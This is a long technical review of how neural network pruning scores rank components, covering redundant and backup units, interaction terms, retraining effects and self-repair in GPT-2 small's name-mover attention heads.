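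Mishra removed attention heads from two models with 1.5 billion weights, taking 40 of 336 heads from one and 44 of 336 from the other. Choosing heads by their effect on the final answer left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower, respectively, than choosing them by their effect on the reasoning. Results for two models with 7 billion weights varied too much to show which method was better for them.

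The near-zero loss can't be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the heads by their effect on the answer after deleting the reasoning from the text, which made the answer hard to predict. Models pruned with these scores were still 27.6 and 35.9 points less accurate than models pruned by the heads' effect on the reasoning. The model has to write good reasoning to solve these problems, so the scores need to measure damage to the reasoning.

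Which score ranks best also depends on the measure used for the final comparison. In one of Mishra's 7-billion-weight models, choosing heads based on the final answer gave lower accuracy on average but a better loss on the reasoning text. Comparing scores by perplexity alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

### What is left of the differences after retraining?

*CoCurve* also reports results for several of the pruned models after the same light retraining, a single pass over a set of instructions and answers. The table shows the average task scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

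| Method | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed | 50% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56.8 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| LLM-Pruner | 56.0 | 51.3 | 47.9 | 44.6 |
| SlimLLM | 56.8 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| SlimGPT | 55.6 | 51.8 | 45.3 | 40.7 |

With 30% removed, the four methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and random removal was nominally the best. The standard error of each average before retraining was about 0.34 points, so differences this small mean very little. LLM-Pruner still had a lower perplexity than random removal (13.0 compared with 15.3). With half the prunable weights removed, it also scored 1.4 points higher than random removal on the tasks, while SlimLLM and SlimGPT scored lower than random removal.

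Retraining raised the task score from 48.0 to 51.3 after pruning with LLM-Pruner, and from 39.0 to 51.9 after random removal. Random removal had deleted more of what the model was using, but the remaining components could learn to make up for it. The similar scores after retraining therefore don't show that the two methods deleted equally unimportant components, because a test after retraining can't distinguish a component that did nothing from one whose function was easy to relearn.

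Hinostroza and colleagues saw a similar pattern with layers. They retrained each pruned model briefly and rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect answers. With 25% of the layers removed, models scored 60.5 when layers were chosen by measured accuracy and 59.6 when chosen by cosine similarity, and random removal was competitive. With 50% removed, the scores were 42.2 for measured accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal, so the choice of layers evidently still mattered when there was more damage to repair. At 75%, all three methods scored only between 9 and 13.

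Retraining has a similar effect when the components are individual weights. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed two of every four weights from nine language models. They then retrained one transformer layer at a time to reproduce the original model's activations, which takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. The table shows average accuracy before and after this retraining for three of the models.

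| Model | Magnitude, before → after | Wanda, before → after | SparseGPT, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3% → 39.3% | 36.8% → 43.1% | 38.5% → 42.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2% → 61.5% | 59.2% → 61.5% | 60.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1% → 69.0% | 69.3% → 69.9% | 69.2% → 69.4% |

In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, magnitude pruning was 18 points behind Wanda before repair and level with it afterward. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights becomes negligible once this kind of repair is available. Their results support this for the four models with at least 14 billion weights, where the final gap between magnitude and Wanda was less than one point. In four of the five smaller models, the gap was between 3 and 4 points, which is not negligible. They didn't report random removal in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much magnitude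 pruning improves on random choice.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained for much longer in *Small LLMs*. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it with each of six methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion tokens. The kind of component removed affected accuracy more than the choice of score did. Average accuracy was 68.1% after removing individual weights with Wanda, 67.5% after removing them with SparseGPT, and 64.4% after removing whole layers.

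Models of the same shapes, trained from random starting weights on the same 50 billion tokens, always did worse than the pruned models. With all 250 billion tokens, the model shaped like the layer-pruned one reached 66.2%, which is better than pruning achieved. The model with Wanda's pattern reached 67.2%, still slightly below its pruned counterpart. So pruning preserves something useful, but enough training can replace much of it, and final accuracy then depends less and less on how well the score ranked the components.

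If the pruned model will be retrained anyway, a better score may not be worth much extra computation. But someone who wants to know which parts the original model uses should measure the damage from pruning before retraining.

### Why older comparisons are hard to use

Researchers noticed problems with comparing whole pruning procedures long before language models. *Neural Network Pruning and Pruning Parameters* (1996) tested two of the most promising methods of the time and found that users had to choose many settings, and poor choices could easily cancel the methods' benefits.

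Blalock and colleagues found that by 2020 the literature had grown much larger but was no easier to interpret. A quarter of the 81 papers they reviewed compared the proposed method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Different ways of retraining after magnitude pruning produced almost as much variation in results as different pruning methods did.

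Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 image networks under controlled conditions. Magnitude generally did better than weight times gradient, and random removal did worst. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results above, magnitude did worse than random removal before retraining. The image networks were retrained and are much smaller, so there is no reason to expect the same order.

The best score also differed between image networks. Ranking all the weights together by weight times gradient beat magnitude pruning within each layer on a VGG network, but lost to it on ResNet-56. In one setting, changing only the random seed changed the accuracy from 88% to 61%. The better method also depended on how network size was measured. Ranking weights across the whole network gave better accuracy for a given number of weights, but ranking them within each layer did so for a given amount of computation.

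Later reviews found that these problems continued. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, argued that badly chosen retraining settings, especially the learning rate (the size of each training step), had distorted published comparisons. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) reported that many papers still compared a pruned network only with the original. I would therefore give little weight to a claim that one score beats another if the results come from different papers.

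### What does pruning destroy first?

Two pruning methods with the same average test score may have damaged different abilities. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* used LLM-Pruner's score to remove increasing shares of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the model's ability to follow instructions failed first. With 30% removed, its score on a test of explicit instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce output in a required format. On questions about knowledge and reasoning, it kept more than half of its original accuracy even with 50% removed.

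Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a failure to answer in the expected form. This would also help explain why brief retraining can help so much. In the same study, retraining on instructions helped more than retraining on mathematics, even on a mathematics test, and most of the improvement was in following instructions.

It is less clear whether pruning destroys rare or common features first. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó studied this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if both dictionaries contained closely matching versions of it.

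By this measure, common features disappeared first. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. The researchers found the same pattern in all three models they tested. They suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to damage them.

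I'm not convinced that the measurement shows this. When two autoencoders were trained on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4% of their features matched. Yet 50% to 80% matched between the original model and lightly pruned versions, apparently because those autoencoders had the same starting weights. A rare feature gets little training, so it may stay close to its starting point in both autoencoders and match for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison between the original and pruned models with autoencoders that have different starting weights would test this explanation.

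The features that survived pruning best also weren't more important to the original model. Borobia and colleagues switched off the 100 features that survived best and the 100 that survived worst, one at a time, and the two groups had similar effects on that model's output. At 30% pruning, Wanda preserved more of Gemma 3 1B's features than magnitude pruning did, but the resulting model made worse predictions, with a perplexity of 822 compared with 333 for magnitude pruning.

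## Why can two parts that do the same job both look unimportant?

If two components can each do the other's job, removing just one does little damage. Both then get low scores when each is removed on its own, although removing both could ruin the output. Measuring the damage more accurately doesn't help, because each single removal really does little damage.

### Four small cases

Suppose a network should output 1, and its error is the squared difference between 1 and its actual output. In each case below, the intact network outputs 1, so the damage from removing a part equals the network's error afterward.

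Two identical units each contribute 0.5 to an output that should be 1. Removing one leaves an output of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25, while removing both leaves an output of 0 and a squared error of 1. If we can readjust the remaining unit, doubling its output restores the correct answer, so removing either unit alone adds no error. Removing both still gives an error of 1, because no unit is left to readjust.

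Suppose a primary unit contributes 1 and a backup supplies whatever is missing, so the backup contributes nothing while the primary works. The output stays at 1 unless both are removed. Finally, suppose one unit contributes 1, another contributes −1, and a third supplies the target output of 1. Removing the positive unit changes the output to 0, and removing the negative one changes it to 2, so either removal causes an error of 1. Removing both leaves the output at 1.

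The last column of the table gives the interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages.

| Pair | Damage from removing either one | Sum of the separate damages | Damage from removing both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two copies, survivor readjusted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

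Scoring units one at a time overstates the importance of a pair whose effects cancel. Each unit has a strong effect by itself, so a pruning method keeps both, although the network doesn't need either. Reed and Marks used such a pair as an extreme example of what these scores leave out. They considered partly correlated units a milder but more common problem.

*What Matters in the Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* (Santacroce, Shen and colleagues, 2023) described the readjusted copies in terms of two properties. A unit is sensitive if its activation times gradient is large, and unique if no weighted sum of other units' outputs can reproduce its own. Two units with the same weights and large gradients are sensitive but not unique, because doubling the output of one makes up for removing the other. The paper found that established pruning methods did not account for uniqueness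 and left redundant units in the model.

Pruning can remove too few or too many copies of a unit, because identical units get identical scores and so sit next to each other in the ranking. If both are above the cutoff, the network keeps a redundant unit, and if both are below it, the network loses a necessary function. Pruning removes exactly one only if the cutoff happens to fall between them.

The error grows with the number of copies. If ten units contribute 0.1 each, removing one does 0.01 damage and removing all ten does 1, which is ten times the sum of their scores. Suppose the network also has ten units that do separate jobs, each with a damage of 0.02, and that these damages add up. A method that removes the ten units with the lowest single-removal damage deletes all the copies, for a total damage of 1. Deleting the other ten would have done 0.2 damage.

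### Interactions in pairs and larger sets

Write D(u) for the damage from removing component u and D(u, v) for the damage from removing u and v together. The interaction is then

I(u, v) = D(u, v) − D(u) − D(v).

When Le Cun and colleagues assumed that damages add up, they were assuming that all interactions are zero.

The single scores understate the joint damage when the interaction is positive and overstate it when the interaction is negative, though removing both parts can still be harmful in the negative case. Suppose a signal passes through two units in turn. Removing either unit, or both, blocks the signal and causes an error of 1. The interaction is −1 because the separate scores count the same loss twice. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may be partly redundant.

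Interactions also depend on how we measure damage. With absolute error instead of squared error, removing one of the two copies causes a damage of 0.5 and removing both causes a damage of 1, so the copies don't interact. Their interaction in the table came from squaring the error. Removing the primary or the backup alone still causes no damage, and removing both causes a damage of 1, so their interaction is the same under both measures.

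*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured interactions between attention heads and MLP layers in a language model with 1.5 billion weights and found them too large to neglect. It reports the size of each interaction divided by the total size of the separate effects. This ratio is 1 for the two copies but undefined for the primary and backup, because their separate effects are both zero.

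For three components, the interaction is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller removals already account for:

I(u, v, w) = D(u, v, w) − D(u, v) − D(u, w) − D(v, w) + D(u) + D(v) + D(w).

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the general version of this rule to changes in a language model's output in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The rule calculates the interaction among a set of parts by adding up the effects of removing each subset, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the subset's size. The effect of removing the whole set is then the sum of the parts' single effects and all the interactions within the set.

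Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three components. Suppose any one of three components can do a job alone. Removing one or two does no damage, and removing all three does 1 unit of damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero even though the three-way interaction is 1. Testing larger sets quickly becomes impractical, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Large joint effects do occur in that model. Gong and colleagues reported that removing three heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects combined.

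### Removing both coupled weights

In the earlier example with four weights, the first two both had a value of 1 and a curvature of 1, and an off-diagonal entry of 0.9 coupled them. Setting both to zero raises the error by

½ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9.

Their Optimal Brain Damage scores are 0.5 each, which add up to 1.0, or about half of the actual damage. Their Optimal Brain Surgeon scores are 0.095 each, which add up to 0.19, or a tenth of it. The more elaborate method is further off because it calculates each score as if the other weight stays and grows to 1.9, which can't happen when both are removed.

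Removing the two weights with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon scores would delete this pair, the worst choice of the six possible pairs. The best choice is to remove one of the coupled weights and the third weight, which raises the error by 0.2765 after the remaining coupled weight is corrected.

Hassibi and Stork's procedure avoids the mistake by computing new scores after each removal. Once the first weight is removed, the second has a value of 1.9, a curvature of 1 and no partner, so its score is 1.9² / 2 = 1.805. The damage from the two removals would total 0.095 + 1.805 = 1.9, which matches the joint damage. The third weight now has the lowest score, 0.1815, so the procedure removes it next.

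If the off-diagonal entry were −0.9 instead, the Optimal Brain Surgeon scores would still be 0.095, because the entry affects them only through its square. But after the first removal, the correction would shrink the second weight to 0.1 instead of raising it to 1.9, and removing both weights would increase the loss by only 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the other weight can also be removed.

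*The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) looks for sets of weights whose removals have effects that cancel out. Because of the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian, how much removing one weight raises the loss depends on which others are removed with it. Yu and colleagues pointed out that Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights after each removal but does not consider how choosing one weight to remove affects the next choice. They conjectured that such methods have not clearly beaten magnitude pruning because they consider each removal alone.

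Recent work often still drops the cross terms when computing scores. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) derived a second-order estimate of the damage from replacing units with constants or with combinations of the remaining units. The full estimate includes terms for pairs of replaced units, but assuming diagonal curvature removes them and leaves a sum of single-unit scores, as in Optimal Brain Damage. To check how closely a pruned network followed the original, Asiaee measured the change in output from all the replacements together instead of using this sum.

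### The limit of a quadratic model

A quadratic model with all its off-diagonal entries can describe copies and cancelling pairs, but it can't describe the primary and backup. To see why, consider changes of x to component u and y to component v, where each component is a weight or a gate. At a minimum of the error, the error curves upwards or stays flat in every direction, so

hᵤᵤx² + 2hᵤᵥxy + hᵥᵥy² ≥ 0

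for every x and y. Suppose that hᵤᵤ is zero but hᵤᵥ is not. With y fixed, a large enough x of the right sign would then make the total negative, which is impossible at a minimum. So if hᵤᵤ is zero, hᵤᵥ must be zero too. More generally,

|hᵤᵥ| ≤ √(hᵤᵤhᵥᵥ).

*What Is a Symmetric Positive Definite Matrix?* (Higham, 2020) gives the strict form of this inequality, which applies at a minimum with no flat directions. It also gives a condition on determinants that applies with or without flat directions.

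Let sᵤ and sᵥ be the Optimal Brain Damage scores of the two components. The inequality implies that the predicted joint damage lies between (√sᵤ − √sᵥ)² and (√sᵤ + √sᵥ)². If both scores equal s, the prediction can be anything from 0 to 4s. The two copies each score 0.25 and reach the upper limit with a joint damage of 1, while the cancelling components each score 1 and reach the lower limit with a joint damage of 0. But if both scores are zero, both limits are zero, so a quadratic model must predict zero joint damage.

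This limit applies to scores that hold all other components fixed. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores allow the other components to adjust, so two components can both score zero even when the predicted damage from removing both is large, as happens with the two copies.

For the primary and backup, let q and b be their gates, both equal to 1 in the intact network. The output is q + (1 − q)b, so the error is

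E = (1 − q)²(1 − b)².

Lowering only one gate leaves the error at zero. Lowering both to 0.9 gives an error of 0.0001, lowering both to 0.5 gives 0.0625, and closing both gives 1. All of this damage comes from the fourth-order term, since the first, second and third derivatives of the error are zero in the intact network. An estimate of the damage from removing both parts would therefore be zero even if it used the full Hessian.

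Measuring the loss of output instead of the squared error would avoid the problem in this example. That loss is (1 − q)(1 − b), and its mixed second derivative is 1, which correctly predicts the joint damage. The inequality doesn't apply because the loss of output isn't at a minimum, because raising q slightly above 1 while lowering b would make it negative. But this method requires computing the mixed derivative for every pair. It would also miss a backup that stays off until the primary has lost half its output, because every derivative involving that backup's gate is zero in the intact network. A unit that turns negative totals into zero could behave this way.

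### When a backup looks just like a useless component

Gong and colleagues proved that measuring each removal directly doesn't solve the problem either. They considered scores computed from three facts about a component in the intact network: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing only that component. Measured saliency and activation times gradient are both scores of this kind.

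Their proof uses the formula above, q + (1 − q)b, where q is now 1 if the primary is present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's activation. The proof also includes an irrelevant component, whose activation doesn't appear in the formula. Both activations are 1, and removing a component sets its activation to 0.

| Measurement | Backup | Irrelevant component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
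| Derivative of the output | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of output when removed from the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of output when removed after the primary | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are the same for both components, so any score computed from them must be the same too. Only the last row differs, and measuring it requires removing the primary first.

The primary looks just as unimportant, because the derivative of the output with respect to q is 1 − b, which is zero, and removing the primary alone has no effect. The primary, the component that would replace it and the irrelevant component therefore all score zero on both measurements.

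The proposition covers only scores that treat each component separately. In this example, the mixed derivative is −1 for the primary and the backup, and 0 for the primary and the irrelevant component, so a pairwise measurement in the intact network would distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component. That measurement would fail for the backup with a threshold described above.

The proposition also doesn't cover scores that use a component's outgoing weights. Such a score could detect that the irrelevant component has no connection to the output. But the example is easy to repair by connecting the component to a unit that never switches on.

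The proof shows that such networks can exist, not that they are common. It uses a single input, on which the primary always works. In varied calibration data, the primary may be weak on some inputs, and a backup that acts on those inputs would get a score above zero. The backups in GPT-2 small leave a faint trace in the intact model. The best intact-state score that Gong and colleagues tested ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

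### "Not needed given the rest" and "does nothing"

If removing only one component causes no damage, the network doesn't need that component as long as everything else stays. Saying the component does nothing is a much stronger claim, because it means that removing it makes no difference no matter which other components are missing.

*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) makes a similar distinction for a classifier's input features. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible classifier less accurate. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone does not, but adding it to some subset of the other features would improve the best classifier that uses that subset. All remaining features are irrelevant.

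In one of their examples, there are five yes-or-no features, and the correct answer is "yes" when the first two differ. The fourth feature is always the opposite of the second, and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. The first feature is strongly relevant. The second and fourth are weakly relevant, since a classifier can do without either one but not both. The third and fifth are irrelevant. Earlier definitions of relevance had no such middle category. Under one of them, all five features were relevant, and under another, none were.

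The two claims also need very different amounts of evidence. Removing one attention head from GPT-2 small can show that the model doesn't need that head when all the others are present. Showing that the head does nothing would require testing it with every subset of the other 143 heads, and there are about 10⁴³ of those. In practice, it's enough to test removals that might actually happen together, because most of the subsets would leave a model that barely works.

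*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) likewise argues that an ablation with no effect is not enough to show that a component is unimportant. It adds that a successful patching experiment, in which copying a component's activation from a run on another input changes the output, doesn't show that the component is necessary. For example, when the primary and backup are both missing, restoring either is sufficient to bring the output back to 1, but neither is necessary, because removing one alone changes nothing.

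For someone who just wants a smaller network, it is enough that a component is not needed given the rest, as long as the rest stays. This works when they remove a single component, or when they remove one at a time and remeasure the others before each removal, as in the cautious procedure that Reed and Marks describe. Once the primary is gone, the measured damage from removing the backup rises from 0 to 1, so the backup stays. Removing several components per round is riskier because the primary and backup start with the same score, so both can easily be removed in the same round.

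The new scores also have to reflect the damage that removing the backup would now cause. After the primary is removed, the squared error is (1 − b)², whose slope at b = 1 is still zero. A score based on that slope would therefore be zero, and the backup would be removed too, while Optimal Brain Damage would correctly give it a score of 1.

Removing one component at a time can still leave unnecessary components in place. If two units cancel each other out, removing both does no damage, but removing either one alone does damage of 1. Measuring again gives the same result, so the procedure never removes the pair.

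## What happens in trained networks when one of several interchangeable parts is removed?

Trained networks often perform almost as well after one part is removed. Sometimes this is because the part did nothing useful, and sometimes it is because later parts change their outputs in response and make up for most of the loss.

### Units that can be dropped and units that duplicate others

Wider image networks usually classify new pictures at least as well as narrower ones, even though they have far more units than they seem to need. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of superfluous unit. A prunable unit can be removed without changing the network's output much. A redundant unit's activation can be reproduced by a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer.

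A unit can be redundant without being prunable, and vice versa. If its outgoing weights are zero, it is prunable even when no other unit resembles it. Suppose instead that two units always have the same activation, 1, and feed an output through weights of 5 and −4, so the output is 1. Both are redundant, because either could produce this output alone with a weight of 1. But removing the first without adjusting the second changes the output to −4, and removing the second without adjusting the first changes it to 5. If the target is 1, the squared errors are 25 and 16, while removing both units gives an error of only 1. Redundancy therefore doesn't guarantee a low saliency score. Casper and colleagues used pairs of this kind to prove that a network can gain redundant units without gaining prunable ones.

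To measure prunability, they switched off random units and counted how many test pictures kept the same label. From this they estimated the share of units that could be removed before 20% of the labels changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. If a layer has 100 units and 30 directions are enough, 70 of its units count as redundant.

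The experiments used several kinds of image network, trained at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. Each doubling of the width more than doubled the numbers of prunable and redundant units, except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet-56 trained on random labels. The number of other units also grew, but usually less than doubled. Among AlexNets that differed only in the spread of their starting weights, some gained more prunable units and others more redundant ones.

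When a network has many copies of a unit, random removal usually leaves at least one of them. If ten units can each do the same job and half of all the units are removed at random, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. A saliency score can delete all ten at once, as in the earlier example with ten copies. This may be another reason why several scores did worse than random removal on language models.

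Transformers have a similar surplus of attention heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, 2019) found that a large percentage of the heads in trained models could be removed without a significant loss of performance, and that some layers could be reduced to a single head. Reducing a layer to one head removes the others together, so it shows more than testing each head separately would. But it doesn't show whether the remaining head can replace the others or whether those heads were doing nothing useful. Researchers need to know what the heads do to tell which is true.

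### The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case comes from the task Li and Janson used to compare replacement values. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies the attention heads that produce this answer.

Some heads first detect that "John" appears twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then write a signal at the last position that steers later heads away from the repeated name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), this signal mostly encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause. The name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the last position. A few negative name movers have the opposite effect, which makes the model less confident. Backup name movers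 normally contribute little, but they take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing.

The model gives every next token a raw score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 2.57 in Gong and colleagues' tests, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers and eight known backups, separately and together, by setting their outputs to zero.

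| Heads removed | Sum of the separate damages | Joint damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the damages nearly add up, and removing either group alone does little harm. Removing all eleven heads halves the margin and does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate removals combined. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Testing each group alone would not have revealed this interaction, even though each test removes several heads at once. Removing a random set of eleven heads showed no comparable effect.

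The model still got 71% of the sentences right without the eleven heads, so other components must supply part of the answer.

### Direct and total effects

A component can raise a token's logit directly, by writing to the residual stream in a way that favours that token, or indirectly, by giving later components information they use. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the component is removed and all the others keep their original outputs. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the responses of later components. Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect.

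In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts, a layer's direct effect on the model's answer was larger than the total effect of removing the layer. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since removing an important layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The researchers used a language model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original top answer.

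Later layers partly compensated for the removal. In some cases a later attention layer contributed much more than before, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

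Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training sometimes breaks components and so favours networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

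Direct effects also show that the eight backups account for only part of how GPT-2 small compensates for losing its name movers. Gong and colleagues added up each group's direct contribution to the margin before and after the removal.

| Heads | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by about 1.1 and that of the other 133 heads by about 1.2, so the backups supplied only about half of the repair. The 133 include the negative name movers, which lower the margin less when the name movers are missing, and this probably accounts for part of the repair.

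In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time. If a head's direct effect on the right token's logit is 0.5, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that favoured the right token raised that token's logit. They identified two partial explanations and concluded that a single clear one was unlikely.

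The first is normalisation. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, and a head in the last layer directly supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If normalisation then scales this up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

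In this case, no other component has taken over the removed one's function. The repair also depends on the replacement value. For one head in the last layer of a small model, replacing its output with zero increased the normalisation scaling on every token examined, while replacing it with the head's output from other text increased the scaling on 91% of them. A low zero-ablation score can therefore be partly a side effect of normalisation.

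The second explanation is that some later units partly cancel what an earlier component writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few units often produced much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing unit of the 11,008 in the layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the units involved varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten strongest repairing units on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

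They also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing is missing, so "backup" describes what these heads do in one type of sentence. Rushing and Nanda suggested that many heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. This explanation fits the name movers, but heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have substitutes.

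### Finding backups by removing the name movers first

A fully dormant backup can have exactly the same single-component measurements as a useless head, as Gong and colleagues proved. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model.

The effect here is the size of the change in the model's whole output, measured as the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. The method doesn't require the right answer, but somebody has to specify the primary heads.

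Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores identified the eight known backups among the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers. They reported the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random backup above a random non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
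| Removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Ranking heads by growth puts about 63 of the 1,064 pairs of a backup and a non-backup head in the wrong order, compared with about 422 when ranking by the effect of removal from the intact model. Measuring only after the name movers are removed isn't enough, because some non-backup heads matter both before and after that removal and also rank high. The growth ranking is weaker at the top than its ROC-AUC suggests, since only four of the first eight heads are known backups.

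Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable disturbance would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and effect on the whole output. Removing the 16 best-matched sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Freezing the normalisation raised the method's ROC-AUC to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result either.

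The comparison somewhat understates how well single removal can work. When Gong and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, the ROC-AUC of single removal rose from 0.603 to 0.753, and that of growth rose to 0.974. The intact model also contains more information about the backups than the table suggests. Ranking its heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an ROC-AUC of 0.93. This score compares heads with one another, so the proof about single-component measurements doesn't apply to it.

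A rise in a head's effect doesn't prove that the head's response causes the repair. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the result varied widely between trials.

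This is good evidence that the backups' response helps to preserve the answer. However, freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient score caused a drop of 1.36, although none was a known backup. A large drop after freezing therefore doesn't identify the backups, and much of the repair probably comes from components that aren't on the documented list.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which models continue with the help of induction heads. After removing the four strongest induction heads, they removed ten more heads, chosen by growth or by another score. Removing the ten chosen by growth did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing ten chosen by ordinary single removal in only five. Averaged over model families, the damage relative to random removal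 was 6.70 for growth and 6.86 for the best gradient score. Growth is clearly better at finding the known backups in GPT-2 small, but these results don't show that it is generally better at finding the heads that matter once others are gone.

### Backups or counterweights?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one are already coupled to it in the intact model, usually working against it. On their account, removing the component weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. The paper therefore disputes that removal brings a substitute into action.

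In one test, four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights had to judge whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two units, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

Instead of simply removing the core, Ahmad and colleagues changed its activation in steps. They described each step by a dose λ, which is 1 at the core's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. For each later component, they then measured its contribution to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

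contribution = a + γλ.

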